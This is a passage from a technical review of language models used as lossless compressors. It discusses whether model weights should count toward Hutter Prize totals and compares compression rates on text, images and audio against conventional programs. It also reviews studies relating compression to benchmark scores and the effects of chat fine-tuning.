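| gzip | 322.6 | none | 32.3% |
| xz | 197.4 | none | 19.7% |
| fx2-cmix | 110.8 | none | 11.1% |
| cmix | 108.2 | none | 10.8% |
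| nncp | 107.3 | none | 10.7% |
| tufazip | 101.1 | 4.3 | 10.5% |
| ts_zip | 135.4 | about 169 | about 30% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 83 | 140,000 | 14,008% |

### Objections to counting the weights

In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, the writer Gwern calls the rule elegant but "practically irrelevant". AI has improved through huge models trained on huge amounts of text, and counting the weights against a one-gigabyte file excludes such models almost automatically. Suppose a new model is one terabyte larger than the old one and saves 0.01 bits per byte. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the new model must compress 800 terabytes of text before its savings offset the extra weights. Gwern also argues that the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI research in 20 years, and that neural networks rose to the top of Mahoney's ranking as soon as the limits on computing were looser.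 That last point is weaker now that hybrids have overtaken the best pure network.

Gwern would stop counting the model's size and have models predict text that does not exist yet. Entrants would submit a frozen model, and the organisers would run it, perhaps every month, on the changes people had made to Wikipedia since the submission. All entries would have the same computing budget. Each would also see the current champion's predictions and be scored on how many more bits it saved than the champion, so copying the champion would score zero.

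The argument for counting the model's size is that it removes any benefit from memorising the test text, so nobody has to check for memorisation. A conventional test holds back some text from training, and Hutter lists several ways this can fail. The web contains many copies of the same documents, so a held-back page may also be in the training data. Secret test files can leak. A network large enough to store most of the internet may have been trained on the test text, and this is hard to detect. If the weights count towards the total size, none of this matters, because each memorised bit adds as much to the model as it would to the compressed file.

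Testing on text written after a model was trained removes most of these problems, though new articles still borrow passages from old ones. In Greene's small experiment, the news articles and a papal encyclical from May 2026 appeared about a year after the Qwen3 weights, so the models could not have stored them. The smallest model still compressed them to 0.80 and 0.71 bits per byte, respectively. Even an old book may not be stored in the weights. The same model needed 2.11 bits per byte for James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, from 1939. The benchmark *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) also scores models by compression rate and does not count the weights.

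Another approach is to limit the decompressor's size without counting it toward the compressed size. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) describes a contest that limited the decompressor to one megabyte and tested 117 programs partly on hidden files. One megabyte is enough for clever code and a small dictionary, but not for a language model.

Recent text is a better test of what a pretrained model knows. Chinchilla's adjusted rate on enwik9 mostly reflects the model's size, 140 gigabytes compared with one gigabyte of text, so a far more knowledgeable model of the same size would score almost the same. The raw rate leaves out the model's size, but on old text it can mix knowledge with memorised passages, and Chinchilla's training data probably included much of Wikipedia, the source of enwik9.

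### Knowledge as bits in the weights

When the weights count toward the compressed size, storing information in them helps only if the model can use it more than once. Suppose a phone number appears once in a file and takes 30 bits to encode. Storing it in the weights also takes about 30 bits, so the total does not change. A spelling rule that saves 2 bits at each of 10,000 places saves 20,000 bits, so it reduces the total if storing it in the weights takes fewer bits than that. In a longer file, more facts come up often enough to be worth storing, which is another reason the best model grows with the amount of text.

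Compressing enwik9 with Chinchilla saves 147 megabytes compared with LZMA2, which is about 0.1% of the size of the model's weights. The rest of the weights could hold knowledge of subjects that rarely come up in the file, or the weights could be an inefficient way of storing what the model knows. The adjusted rate cannot show which explanation is right.

The size of the weights on disk is only an upper limit on the information in them. The starting network in He's work needs about one bit per parameter, compared with 16 for Chinchilla. If Chinchilla's weights could shrink as far without losing accuracy, which is unlikely, they would take about 9 gigabytes and the break-even point would fall from 950 gigabytes to about 60.

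Online learning can give a tighter limit. Decompressing the whole tufazip archive recovers the Wikipedia text and also recreates the network's final weights, because the decoder repeats all the training. The 105-megabyte archive therefore fully describes both the text and a trained network whose weights would take 326 megabytes if stored directly at two bytes each.

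## How well language models compress text, code, images and sound

The rates in this section are raw, meaning they exclude the size of the model's weights. They measure how well a model predicts each kind of data, but they favour language models over programs such as cmix, which store almost no knowledge in advance.

The reference results come from Delétang and colleagues, who in 2023 split Wikipedia text, photographs and recorded speech into chunks of 2,048 bytes and compressed each chunk separately with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. An image chunk was a greyscale patch of 32 by 64 pixels. A speech chunk was about an eighth of a second long, with each sample reduced from 16 bits to 8. Chinchilla compressed the text chunks to 8.3% of their size, the image chunks to 48.0% and the speech chunks to 21.0%.

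The paper's abstract gives lower figures for images and speech, 43.4% and 16.4%, and the published version still contains both pairs. The 4.6-point gap in each case looks more like a change in how the team counted some fixed overhead than a typing error, but the paper doesn't explain it. The higher figures are better to use because later studies quote them and they belong to the same set of measurements as the paper's other results.

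The image and sound rates each include 12.5 percentage points that don't depend on the model's predictions. Chinchilla accepts plain text characters, which use only 7 of a byte's 8 bits. Delétang and colleagues therefore halved the value of every image and sound byte before giving it to the model, and stored the dropped bit uncompressed. The data the model compressed accounts for only 8.5 points of the 21.0% rate for speech.

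Later studies changed the models, the data and the baselines. Li and colleagues published a revised version of their LMCompress work in 2025 as *Lossless data compression by large models*, with new measurements. Tsai and Tacconelli used small open models on Wikipedia and other files. Haddadi and Teahan (2026), in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, tested text in eight languages. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, tested studio-quality music instead of the 8-bit speech used earlier. In the table, "chunk" means the amount of data the model sees at once, and it is listed where the study reports it.

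| Data | Study | Model (parameters) | Chunk | Rate | Conventional baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 1 GB | Delétang and colleagues | Chinchilla (70 billion) | 2,048 bytes | 8.3% | LZMA2, 23.0% |
| Wikipedia, 1 GB | Tsai | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 2,048 tokens | 8.5% | gzip, 33.6% |
| Wikipedia, 100 MB | Tacconelli | SmolLM2 (135 million) with helpers | 2,048 tokens | 11.7% | cmix, 14.6% |
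| UK government report | Tacconelli | SmolLM2 (135 million) with helpers | 2,048 tokens | 9.0% | cmix, 14.3% |
| Medical abstracts | Li and colleagues | Llama 3 (8 billion), fine-tuned | 8,192 | 9.1% | zpaq, 18.9% |
| European law | Li and colleagues | Llama 3 (8 billion), fine-tuned | 8,192 | 4.9% | zpaq, 15.9% |
| Hindi stories | Haddadi and Teahan | Llama 3.2 (1 billion), rank code | varies | 32.2% | LZMA, 8.8% |
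| Greyscale patches | Delétang and colleagues | Chinchilla (70 billion) | 2,048 bytes | 48.0% | PNG, 58.5% |
| Colour photographs | Li and colleagues | bGPT (0.3 billion) | – | 28.6% | JPEG XL, 31.2% |
| Colour photographs | Li and colleagues | iGPT | 1,024 pixels | 14.6% (doubtful) | JPEG XL, 31.2% |
| Video, static scenes | Li and colleagues | iGPT | 1,024 pixels | 13.1% (doubtful) | H.265, 21.1% |
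| Speech, 8-bit | Delétang and colleagues | Chinchilla (70 billion) | 2,048 bytes | 21.0% | FLAC, 30.3% |
| Speech, VoxPopuli recordings | Li and colleagues | bGPT (0.3 billion) | 8,192 | 20.8% | OptimFROG, 27.2% |
| Speech, 16-bit | Long and colleagues | Llama 2 (7 billion) | 1,024 samples | 61.0% | FLAC, 57.5% |
| Speech, 16-bit | Long and colleagues | Trained on audio (90 million) | – | 47.4% | FLAC, 57.5% |
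| Music, 24-bit | Long and colleagues | Trained on audio (90 million) | – | 67.6% | FLAC, 61.3% |

Language models compress English text into files 20% to 75% smaller than the baselines'. On images and sound, the convincing gains come from models trained on that kind of data. Their lead over good specialised compressors is much smaller than the lead on text, and it disappears on 24-bit music.

### Short chunks and weak baselines

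A conventional compressor learns everything it knows from the file itself, so it starts each chunk from nothing. In chunks of 2,048 bytes, gzip compresses Wikipedia to 48%, but it reaches 32% on the whole file. The supplement to *Lossless data compression by large models* measures this effect on medical abstracts with two stronger programs, 7z and zpaq, a relative of PAQ:

| Chunk | 7z | zpaq |
|---|---|---|
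| 8,192 | 42.0% | 47.8% |
| 16,384 | 38.2% | 38.1% |
| 32,768 | 35.3% | 32.2% |
| Whole collection | 23.9% | 18.9% |

With the smallest chunks, zpaq does worse than 7z. It does much better on the whole collection, because it has enough text to train its many small models. The supplement's main comparison lists zpaq at only 25.1% on these abstracts. LMCompress's files are 64% smaller than that result and still 52% smaller than zpaq's best.

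The choice of baseline matters as much as the chunk size. Tsai compares Llama 3.2 only with gzip, and Llama's file is 75% smaller than gzip's. The best conventional programs compress the same gigabyte to about 11% of its original size, and Llama's file is only roughly a fifth smaller than theirs.

Short chunks are a fair test if the files to be compressed are short. *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* is 152 kilobytes long, and Tacconelli found that cmix compressed it to 20.4% of its original size, compared with 14.6% for 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. Bellard's nncp, which learns as it compresses, reduced *Alice* only to 49.5%, worse than gzip's 35.6%. Tacconelli's program, Nacrith, which uses a pretrained model, reduced it to 11.5%. A pretrained model helps most when a file is too short for a compressor to learn much from it.

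### Context length and fine-tuning

A longer context also helps language models, but by less, because they already have so much knowledge from training. Tsai found that the rate on Wikipedia fell by about one percentage point with each step in context length, up to 4,096 tokens. The exception was SmolLM, a family of small models designed for contexts of at most 2,048 tokens, whose rate rose sharply beyond that length. On medical abstracts, doubling the context from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered LMCompress's rate from 9.4% to 9.1%.

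Differences in context also help explain why Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, almost matches Chinchilla, with 70 billion, in the table. Llama's 2,048 tokens of English are about 8,000 bytes, roughly four times as much text as Chinchilla saw at once. Chinchilla's 1-billion-parameter version, with the short chunks, reached 11.3%. Llama is also newer and may have trained on more copies of Wikipedia, so the comparison does not show that size has stopped mattering.

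Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a narrower kind of text. Li and colleagues found smaller gains from it in the published version of their work, which uses a longer context, than in the first version. The gain fell from 28% to 16% on European law and from 8% to almost nothing on medical abstracts, probably because the model can pick up from a long context much of what it would learn from fine-tuning, such as the standard phrases and layout of the documents. Legal texts repeat long formulas across documents, which may be why they still benefit.

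### How much of the rate comes from the language model

A compressor built around a language model contains other parts, and these can change the result a great deal. Tacconelli switched on the parts of Nacrith one at a time for the first megabyte of a Wikipedia extract. The bits per byte fell as follows:

- 1.82 with the language model and a coder that rounds probabilities coarsely.
- 1.30 with finer rounding.
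- 1.29 with a small correction that adjusts the model's probabilities after every token.
- 0.90 with a table of short token sequences that replaces the model wherever the table is confident.

Finer rounding and the table account for nearly all of the improvement, and neither makes the language model better. The table's contribution is surprisingly large. When Nacrith blended the table's predictions with the model's instead of switching between them, the blend soon gave the table almost no weight, because the model predicted better overall. Tacconelli attributes the table's contribution to its near-perfect predictions on the few kinds of token where it is confident. The table can also draw on the whole file, while the model uses only the last 2,048 tokens.

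The same language model can give different compression rates in different programs. Nacrith and an earlier compressor, FineZip, both used the same SmolLM2 model on the UK government report, but Nacrith reached 9.0% and FineZip 12.2%. A three-point difference between two compressors may therefore not reflect any difference in how well their models have learned the language.

### Test text that the model has already seen

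Public test files are old and widely copied. Tacconelli says that *Alice* and the Wikipedia extract are almost certainly in SmolLM2's training data, and they are probably in Llama's and Chinchilla's too.

To check whether memorisation explains the rates, Tacconelli compressed a technical report on deprivation in England that the UK government published in October 2025, a year after SmolLM2's release. Nacrith compressed it to 9.0% of its original size, better than the 11.5% it reached on *Alice*. Tacconelli concludes that memorisation isn't the main source of the results.

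That conclusion holds, but the report is also an easier document. The conventional program xz compresses it to 21.7%, compared with 31.9% for *Alice*. Measuring each language model against cmix, which has no memory of either text, removes most of this difference:

| Compressor | File size compared with cmix, *Alice* | File size compared with cmix, 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Nacrith | 44% smaller | 37% smaller |
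| ts_zip | 30% smaller | 16% smaller |

Both language models keep a lead over cmix on text they can't have seen, but the lead is smaller, and ts_zip's almost halves. Some of the change may be because the report is twice as long as *Alice*, which gives cmix more to learn from. The rest is what one would expect if the models had partly memorised *Alice*.

Language models compress new English prose much better than conventional programs do. Greene's test on 2026 news, in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters reached a rate of 10%, also supports this. The exact lead on older benchmarks is less certain. LMCompress reached 4.9% on European law, but those documents, like the medical abstracts, were public for years before Meta trained Llama 3, and Li and colleagues did not test later ones.

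### Text written by language models

If a model writes text by sampling each token from its own probabilities, a compressor based on that model uses exactly the distribution that produced the text. The excess code length is then zero, and the expected file size is the entropy of that distribution.

Chatbots often sample at a lower "temperature", a setting that makes likely tokens even more likely. This lowers the entropy of the text, and a compressor that applies the same setting still reaches the ideal length. If the model always picks its most likely token, the prompt determines the whole text, so the file only has to store the prompt and the number of tokens. A different model compresses the same text less well, because its probabilities differ from those of the model that wrote it.

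This advantage depends on knowing which model wrote the text and under what instructions. Without the prompt, the compressor has to infer from the text what the prompt asked for, which takes extra bits, mainly at the beginning of the text.

Conventional compressors also benefit when machine-written text is repetitive. Haddadi and Teahan's Hindi data came from a version of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. LZMA compressed it to 8.8% of its original size, the lowest rate any conventional program reached on their twelve files. The rate is low partly because Hindi letters take three bytes each, which leaves more redundancy to remove.

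### Other languages and program code

Haddadi and Teahan found language models to be much worse compressors than the other studies did. They tested the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 100-megabyte files in English, Spanish, Chinese, Hindi, French, German, Arabic and Farsi. LZMA compressed every file better than the model did, and the gap was widest outside English. On French, for example, the model's compression rate was 32.3% and LZMA's was 16.8% (lower is better).

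However, Haddadi and Teahan's results are a poor measure of the model's predictions. They got 28.0% on a short extract from Wikipedia, while Tsai reached 8.7% on a longer one with the same model, also cut to 4 bits per weight. To save time, Haddadi and Teahan replaced arithmetic coding with a rank code compressed with bzip2. Rank codes have made files up to about 50% larger in other studies, which is too little to explain a threefold difference, so something else in the set-up probably worsened the model's performance too.

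One of the baselines also had an unfair advantage. The best figure for English Wikipedia, 21.5%, comes from a version of Teahan's own Tawa toolkit that had already trained on the file being compressed. The trained model takes up about 178 megabytes, more than the original file, and the 21.5% does not include it. Without training on the file first, Tawa reaches 23.9%.

Tsai's results with arithmetic coding look quite different. Llama 3.2 compressed text to less than 12% of its original size in every language Meta had optimised it for, including French, Spanish and Thai. It compressed Russian nearly as well, but did worse on Arabic and traditional Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen2 did better on Chinese and Japanese despite having half as many parameters. The SmolLM models, trained mostly on English, did much worse on languages with other scripts. The amount of training text in a language seems to matter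 more than the language itself.

Program code was among the easiest material for all of Tsai's models to compress. Code has strict syntax and many repeated names, and the training data contains a great deal of it. Tsai compared the models only with gzip, so it is unclear how much better they are than stronger compression programs.

### Scrambled text

Haddadi and Teahan also altered the Wikipedia extract in two ways. These tests are more informative than their comparison across languages because the model, the coder and the original text stay the same, so the weaknesses of the set-up matter less.

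In the first version, words were swapped until the sentences made no sense. This made the conventional compressors' files 7% to 15% larger and the language model's file 26% larger. Much of the model's advantage comes from word order, which the swapping destroyed.

The second version replaced each letter with another one. This preserved all the patterns within the file, so the conventional programs compressed it to almost the same size as before. The language model's compression rate rose from 28.0% to 63.4%, which added about 37 megabytes to its compressed file.

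The scrambled file contains almost no more information than the original. A program could store the key, one of 26! possible rearrangements of the alphabet, in about 88 bits, then undo the substitution and compress the original text. A Solomonoff predictor would need at most a fixed number of extra bits to learn the substitution, however long the file. Llama 3.2 did not work out the key from its context, although a person can solve this kind of puzzle in a few minutes. A larger model might do better, but the test shows how much a small model's compression depends on recognising familiar words.

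Haddadi and Teahan were puzzled that the model compressed the letter-substituted file far worse than the word-swapped file, even though it guessed the next token correctly about as often in both. Tokenisation is a likely explanation. A familiar word is usually one token, but a nonsense word breaks into several. The substituted file took twice as long to compress, which suggests it had about twice as many tokens. Because the hit rate is an average per token and the compressed size depends on the total over all tokens, a file with more tokens can compress worse at the same hit rate.

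### Tokenisation as a first compression step

Tokenisation is a form of lossless compression. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. With a vocabulary of 20,000, a token's number fits in 15 bits. If an average token covers 4 bytes, or 32 bits, storing the token numbers reduces the text to 47% of its original size before any model makes a prediction.

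Delétang and colleagues tested whether this first step improves the final compression rate. They trained transformers of three sizes on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, using either single characters as tokens or byte-pair vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. The table shows some of the rates they report for enwik9.

| Tokens | 200,000 parameters | 6.4 million | 38 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 22.9% | 13.6% | 6.4% |
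| 1,000 | 25.4% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| 5,000 | 23.1% | 17.1% | 8.7% |
| 20,000 | 19.3% | 16.4% | 9.0% |

A larger tokenizer vocabulary shortens the sequence, so more text fits into the context window, but it also makes each prediction harder because the model has to spread its probabilities over more options. The smallest network compressed best with the largest vocabulary, though small vocabularies did worse than single characters. The two larger networks compressed best with single characters, apparently because a large network can learn the spelling patterns that a tokenizer builds in.

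The rates in the last column are doubtful. A network with 38 million parameters, trained on 100 megabytes, compresses the same file better than Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. This may be partly because the network trained on the first tenth of enwik9, but even if that tenth took no space, the rest would have a rate of about 7%. The ranking of the tokenizers within the column is more useful than the rates.

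Large language models still use big vocabularies, mainly for speed. With single characters as tokens, they would take about four times as many steps to process the same text, and a transformer's computation grows faster than the length of its input.

### Images and video

A text-trained model receives an image as a sequence of numbers, so the pixel directly above the one it is predicting is 64 places back in the greyscale patches that Delétang and colleagues used, and much further back in a full photograph. Chinchilla still beat PNG, a format from the 1990s. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression* that a simple use of language models on images falls short, and they built a method around predicting the next pixel instead.

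Li and colleagues used models trained on images. Their strongest result came from iGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. It compressed one set of photographs to 14.6% of their original size, compared with 31.2% for JPEG XL, a modern image format. On photographs from ImageNet, the source of Delétang and colleagues' patches, iGPT reached 17.7% and JPEG XL 39.0%.

The iGPT figures are open to doubt because OpenAI trained the model on pictures reduced to a palette of 512 colours, which takes 9 bits per pixel. A normal colour photograph has 24 bits per pixel, 8 each for red, green and blue. A lossless compressor would have to store the detail that the palette drops. Neither the preprint's description of the method nor the supplement to the published version explains how LMCompress does this.

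The preprint says only that LMCompress codes the red, green and blue values as three separate sequences. Tsai's summary of the method has the model give a probability to each value from 0 to 255, but iGPT's outputs are probabilities for palette colours. There are two obvious ways around this:

- LMCompress could treat the values 0 to 255 as the first 256 colours of the palette. This would lose nothing, but the model would see the wrong colours and should predict badly.
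- It could replace each value with the closest palette colour and store the difference separately. This would also be lossless, but the differences would take up space.

At a rate of 14.6%, each pixel takes 3.5 bits, which must cover both the palette colour and all the missing detail. JPEG XL needs 7.5 bits per pixel. LMCompress also doesn't use the strong similarity between a pixel's red, green and blue values, which good image formats exploit. The 14.6% figure may be right, but it isn't safe to rely on without an account of the missing step.

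A second result in the supplement avoids this problem because it uses bGPT, a model that reads raw bytes and can therefore represent all 256 values. bGPT compressed the first set of photographs to 28.6% of their original size and the ImageNet set to 34.0%, making the files 8% and 13% smaller than JPEG XL's. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than the halving that iGPT seemed to achieve.

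The comparisons have other weaknesses. In the preprint, Li and colleagues tested only 197 images and gave JPEG XL's rate on ImageNet as 52.6%, but the published version gives 39.0%. They also list Chinchilla's 48% next to JPEG XL's 39% as if both came from the same test, but Chinchilla compressed small greyscale patches and JPEG XL compressed whole colour images.

The doubt about iGPT also applies to video, because LMCompress compresses each frame with iGPT as a separate photograph. It reduced static scenes to 13.1% of their original size, compared with 21.1% for H.265, a video standard that saves space by describing how each frame differs from its neighbours. On scenes with a lot of movement, the figures were 19.6% and 28.5%. The preprint tested ten clips. Such a large advantage on static scenes would be surprising for a compressor that ignores the similarity between frames.

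### Sound

For speech, Li and colleagues replaced the preprint's fine-tuned Llama, which has 8 billion parameters, with a 0.3-billion-parameter version of bGPT trained on audio. The table gives the rates on three collections of recordings. "Llama-type model" refers to the method of Delétang and colleagues, which uses a language model trained on text.

| Collection | FLAC | OptimFROG | Llama-type model | bGPT |
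|---|---|---|---|---|
| LJSpeech | 41.3% | 25.4% | 24.6% | 18.3% |
| Common Voice | 35.5% | 19.2% | 19.6% | 12.3% |
| VoxPopuli | 40.0% | 27.2% | 26.3% | 20.8% |

FLAC is the most common lossless audio format, but it prioritizes speed over file size. OptimFROG is slower and compresses much better. The model trained only on text easily beats FLAC but roughly ties with OptimFROG, so its win over FLAC is less significant than it seems. bGPT, a much smaller model trained on a lot of audio, beats both, with files 23% to 36% smaller than OptimFROG's. Its compression rate stayed between 20.4% and 20.8% for context lengths of 4,096 to 8,192.

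According to Long and colleagues, earlier work on language models covers only 8-bit audio, while CDs use 16 bits per sample and studios often use 24. At 16 bits, their compression ratio (original size over compressed size) is on average 18% higher than FLAC's, which means files about 15% smaller.

With one token per sample, a 16-bit recording needs a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. A 24-bit recording needs 16.8 million, which would give the output layer alone about 12 billion parameters. Long and colleagues split each sample into bytes, from the most to the least significant, so that 256 tokens are enough for any recording. At 16 bits, this also compressed slightly better than using whole samples on most of their collections.

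Transformers with 90 million parameters, trained directly on audio, compressed some 8-bit recordings far better than FLAC. They shrank a collection of Beethoven piano sonatas to 12.6% of its original size, compared with 59.2% for FLAC, though the collection is all solo piano, which makes the sound easy to learn. At 16 bits they beat FLAC on every collection, by 6% on birdsong and 23% on sound effects. On 24-bit commercial music they did worse, compressing it to 67.6% compared with FLAC's 61.3%.

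Long and colleagues suggest that much of the extra detail in 24-bit music is inaudible noise. A model can learn melody, rhythm and the sound of an instrument, but noise is unpredictable, and FLAC's simple code for small random values is already close to the best possible. As noise takes up more of the file, a better predictor can save less space. This would also explain why the text-trained Llama 2 beat FLAC on one set of 8-bit recordings but lost to it on all the 16-bit and 24-bit ones.

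Long and colleagues used FLAC as their only conventional baseline. Since OptimFROG beat FLAC by a wide margin on speech, the 15% lead at 16 bits might shrink or disappear against a stronger program.

### Binary files

Most files on a computer are neither plain text nor raw images and sound. Bellard warns on the *ts_zip* page that the program won't compress binary files much. Nacrith accepts binary files, but it uses the language model only on stretches of readable text and compresses the rest with LZMA or gzip. How well it compresses a binary file therefore depends on how much text the file contains.

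Tsai tested language models on PDF files and found that compression depended heavily on how the bytes were presented. Reading the bytes as if they were text gave about the same compression rate as gzip. Using the tokens that the vocabulary reserves for single bytes worked better. The best method wrote each byte as a number from 0 to 255, using the ordinary tokens for those numbers. The models had probably seen many lists of numbers in training but few sequences of raw byte tokens.

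PDFs are also hard to compress further, because they usually store their text and pictures in compressed form. Good compression removes the patterns from data, so what remains looks random to any predictor that doesn't undo the compression first. Encrypted files are harder still, because no efficient method can recover the patterns without the key.

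## Whether models that compress better also perform better on tests

The Hutter Prize rests on the idea that better compression leads to greater intelligence. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured how well 31 public language models compressed new text and scored on 12 standard tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Models that compressed better scored higher, and the results lay close to a straight line.

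A correlation coefficient of −1 means the points lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The coefficient was −0.93 across all three areas combined, −0.935 for knowledge, −0.937 for programming and −0.953 for mathematics. A model's average score was typically about 3 points from the line.

### How the 2024 study worked

Huang and colleagues made several choices to keep the comparison fair:

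- They matched the text to the test. For knowledge they used web pages, for programming they used Python code from GitHub, and for mathematics they used papers from the preprint server arXiv, with roughly 100 million characters of each. When they compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages instead, the correlation was much weaker.
- They used the newest text available, from June to October 2023, to limit contamination.
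- They counted bits per character, not per token, because the models have different tokenizers.
- They gave every model a context of 1,900 tokens. A longer context improves compression but does not help with short test questions, so models with long contexts would otherwise have looked like better compressors for no relevant reason.
- They tested only base models, which have finished pretraining but have had no further training as chatbots.

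The table shows some of their results for mathematics. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, except for Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion in total and uses only some of them for each token.

| Model | Bits per character | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 0.541 | 17.3 |
| Llama 1 7B | 0.510 | 19.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.443 | 35.0 |
| Llama 1 65B | 0.441 | 34.9 |
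| Llemma 34B | 0.416 | 42.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.415 | 58.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.394 | 48.9 |

Llama 1 65B is about nine times the size of Mistral 7B, but the two compress mathematics papers almost equally well and get almost the same score on mathematics tests. Qwen 72B scores much higher than expected from how well it compresses the papers. Huang and colleagues found that the Qwen models gave suspiciously high probabilities to the text of two of the mathematics tests, which suggests that the tests or their practice questions were in the training data. They therefore excluded the three Qwen models when calculating the correlation for mathematics, which was −0.953. Including them changes the correlation to −0.89, based on the published figures.

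The link was also weaker on some individual tests. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a described event, the correlation was −0.881, partly because most models already scored near the top. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it was −0.890, but it strengthened to −0.930 when the researchers measured compression on textbooks.

### Straight line or curve

The relationship between compression and test scores cannot be linear over the whole range, because scores have a floor and a ceiling. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2 per token. After that, accuracy rose steadily. Scores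 on two sets of mathematics word problems and a Chinese exam began to rise at nearly the same loss, whereas scores on easier tests improved from the start. Huang and colleagues studied only well-trained models, and they warn that their result may not apply to models that have yet to acquire the ability being tested.

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the programming comparison with newer code models and found no clear correlation between compression and test scores. They suspected that the scores were unreliable, because base models often reply in the wrong format or with placeholders such as "todo", and some have seen instruction-style data in pretraining, which inflates their scores.

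They therefore trained each model briefly on 4,995 examples in the format of the tests, until almost none of its answers were empty. For StarCoder2 3B, empty answers on one test fell from 136 to 1. They also added tests of repairing, explaining and reasoning about code, and included languages other than Python. With these changes, the correlation was −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself.

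With a logarithmic relation, each equal reduction in bits multiplies the score by the same factor. If going from 0.35 to 0.30 bits per character doubles a score from 10 to 20, going to 0.25 doubles it again to 40, where a straight line would give 30. Xuyang and colleagues report a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the linear one. These numbers may not be comparable, since an error in the logarithm of a score is in different units from an error in the score itself. The curve must also flatten before the score reaches 100%. An S-shaped curve, flat at chance level, steep in the middle and flat near the top, would fit all of these findings. A short stretch of its middle would look straight.

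The fit between compression and test scores was worse for single tasks than for the combined score, and worse for the database language SQL than for Python. One multi-language test showed no usable relation, partly because the Qwen models kept producing long, meaningless continuations and scored in single digits.

### Information capacity

A large model usually compresses better than a small one but needs more computing. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) propose a measure that takes both into account in *Information Capacity*:

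information capacity = (s − c + b) / log₂ F

Here s is the average size in bits of a token in the original text, c is the token's average code length under the model, b is a constant adjustment specific to each collection of text, and F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per token. For the base version of Qwen3 8B on a mixed collection, s is 33.80, c is 2.87, b is −24 and F is 15.4 billion, so the information capacity is 6.93 / 33.85, or about 0.205.

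Models of different sizes from the same series have nearly the same information capacity, so developers can estimate the loss of a large model from that of a small one. For Qwen1.5, an estimate based on the 0.5-billion-parameter model was within 0.5% of the 72-billion-parameter model's actual loss. The capacities are similar partly because Yuan and colleagues chose b to make them so. Without b, the measure falls steadily as models get larger.

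The tokenizer has a surprisingly large effect on information capacity. Across 56 open models, information capacity had a correlation above 0.98 with the average amount of text per token. Llama 3.1 8B has a shorter code length per token than Qwen3 8B (2.82 bits against 2.87), but its tokens cover less text (32.84 bits against 33.80). Qwen's compressed files would be only about 1% smaller than Llama's, but its information capacity is 15% higher.

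Information capacity correlates with test scores when the text being compressed suits the test. Gemma 3 12B has an information capacity of 0.039 on program code and scores 25.7 on a programming test, while three other models with values above 0.15 score between 57.0 and 61.6. But the measure depends heavily on the tokenizer, so it is better suited to comparing running costs than to testing whether better compression makes models more capable.

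### Why chat models compress worse

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities of ordinary text. Fine-tuning for chat first trains the model to predict good replies to users' requests, and then often uses reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more likely. A model that always gives the best answer can do very well in reinforcement learning, but a compressor needs to allow for everything people might write. If 1 in 8 people complete "My favourite colour is" with "green", the ideal code length for "green" is 3 bits. A chat model that almost always answers "blue" and gives "green" a probability of 1/1,000 needs about 10 bits.

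*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tracks this narrowing in OLMo 2, whose developers released every training stage. The model is told to draw samples from a stated distribution, and the paper measures the distance between the samples and that distribution, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after training on example replies, 0.411 after training on preferences between replies and 0.442 after reinforcement learning.

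Post-training also worsens compression. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compares models by perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss. The chat version of a 7-billion-parameter Llama had a perplexity more than 4 points higher than the base version, although it predicted conversational phrases better. *PLLuM* (2025) reports a slight rise for a Polish model. Yuan and colleagues found that compression worsened more in recent models with more elaborate reinforcement learning. For Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, their figures imply that the code length rises from 2.61 to about 3.20 bits per token, making the compressed text about 22% larger.

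A chat model can therefore compress worse than its base model and still do better on tests. Better compression in a base model also doesn't always lead to better scores in the chat model made from it. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo 1B kept improving as pretraining went from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens. After the same instruction training, however, the version with more pretraining did up to 3% worse on instruction following and about 2% worse on a science test. Longer pretraining had made its weights more sensitive to later changes. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may matter less for large models.

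### Testing the strongest models of 2026

Measuring a model's bits per character on a text requires the probability that the model gives to each actual next token. Anyone can get these probabilities from a model with public weights. The strongest models of 2026 are closed, and their developers offer them only after fine-tuning. A service that returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens would not be enough, because the actual next token is often not among them. Even full probabilities would describe the fine-tuned model, not its base model. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the 2024 study on these models, though the developers could.

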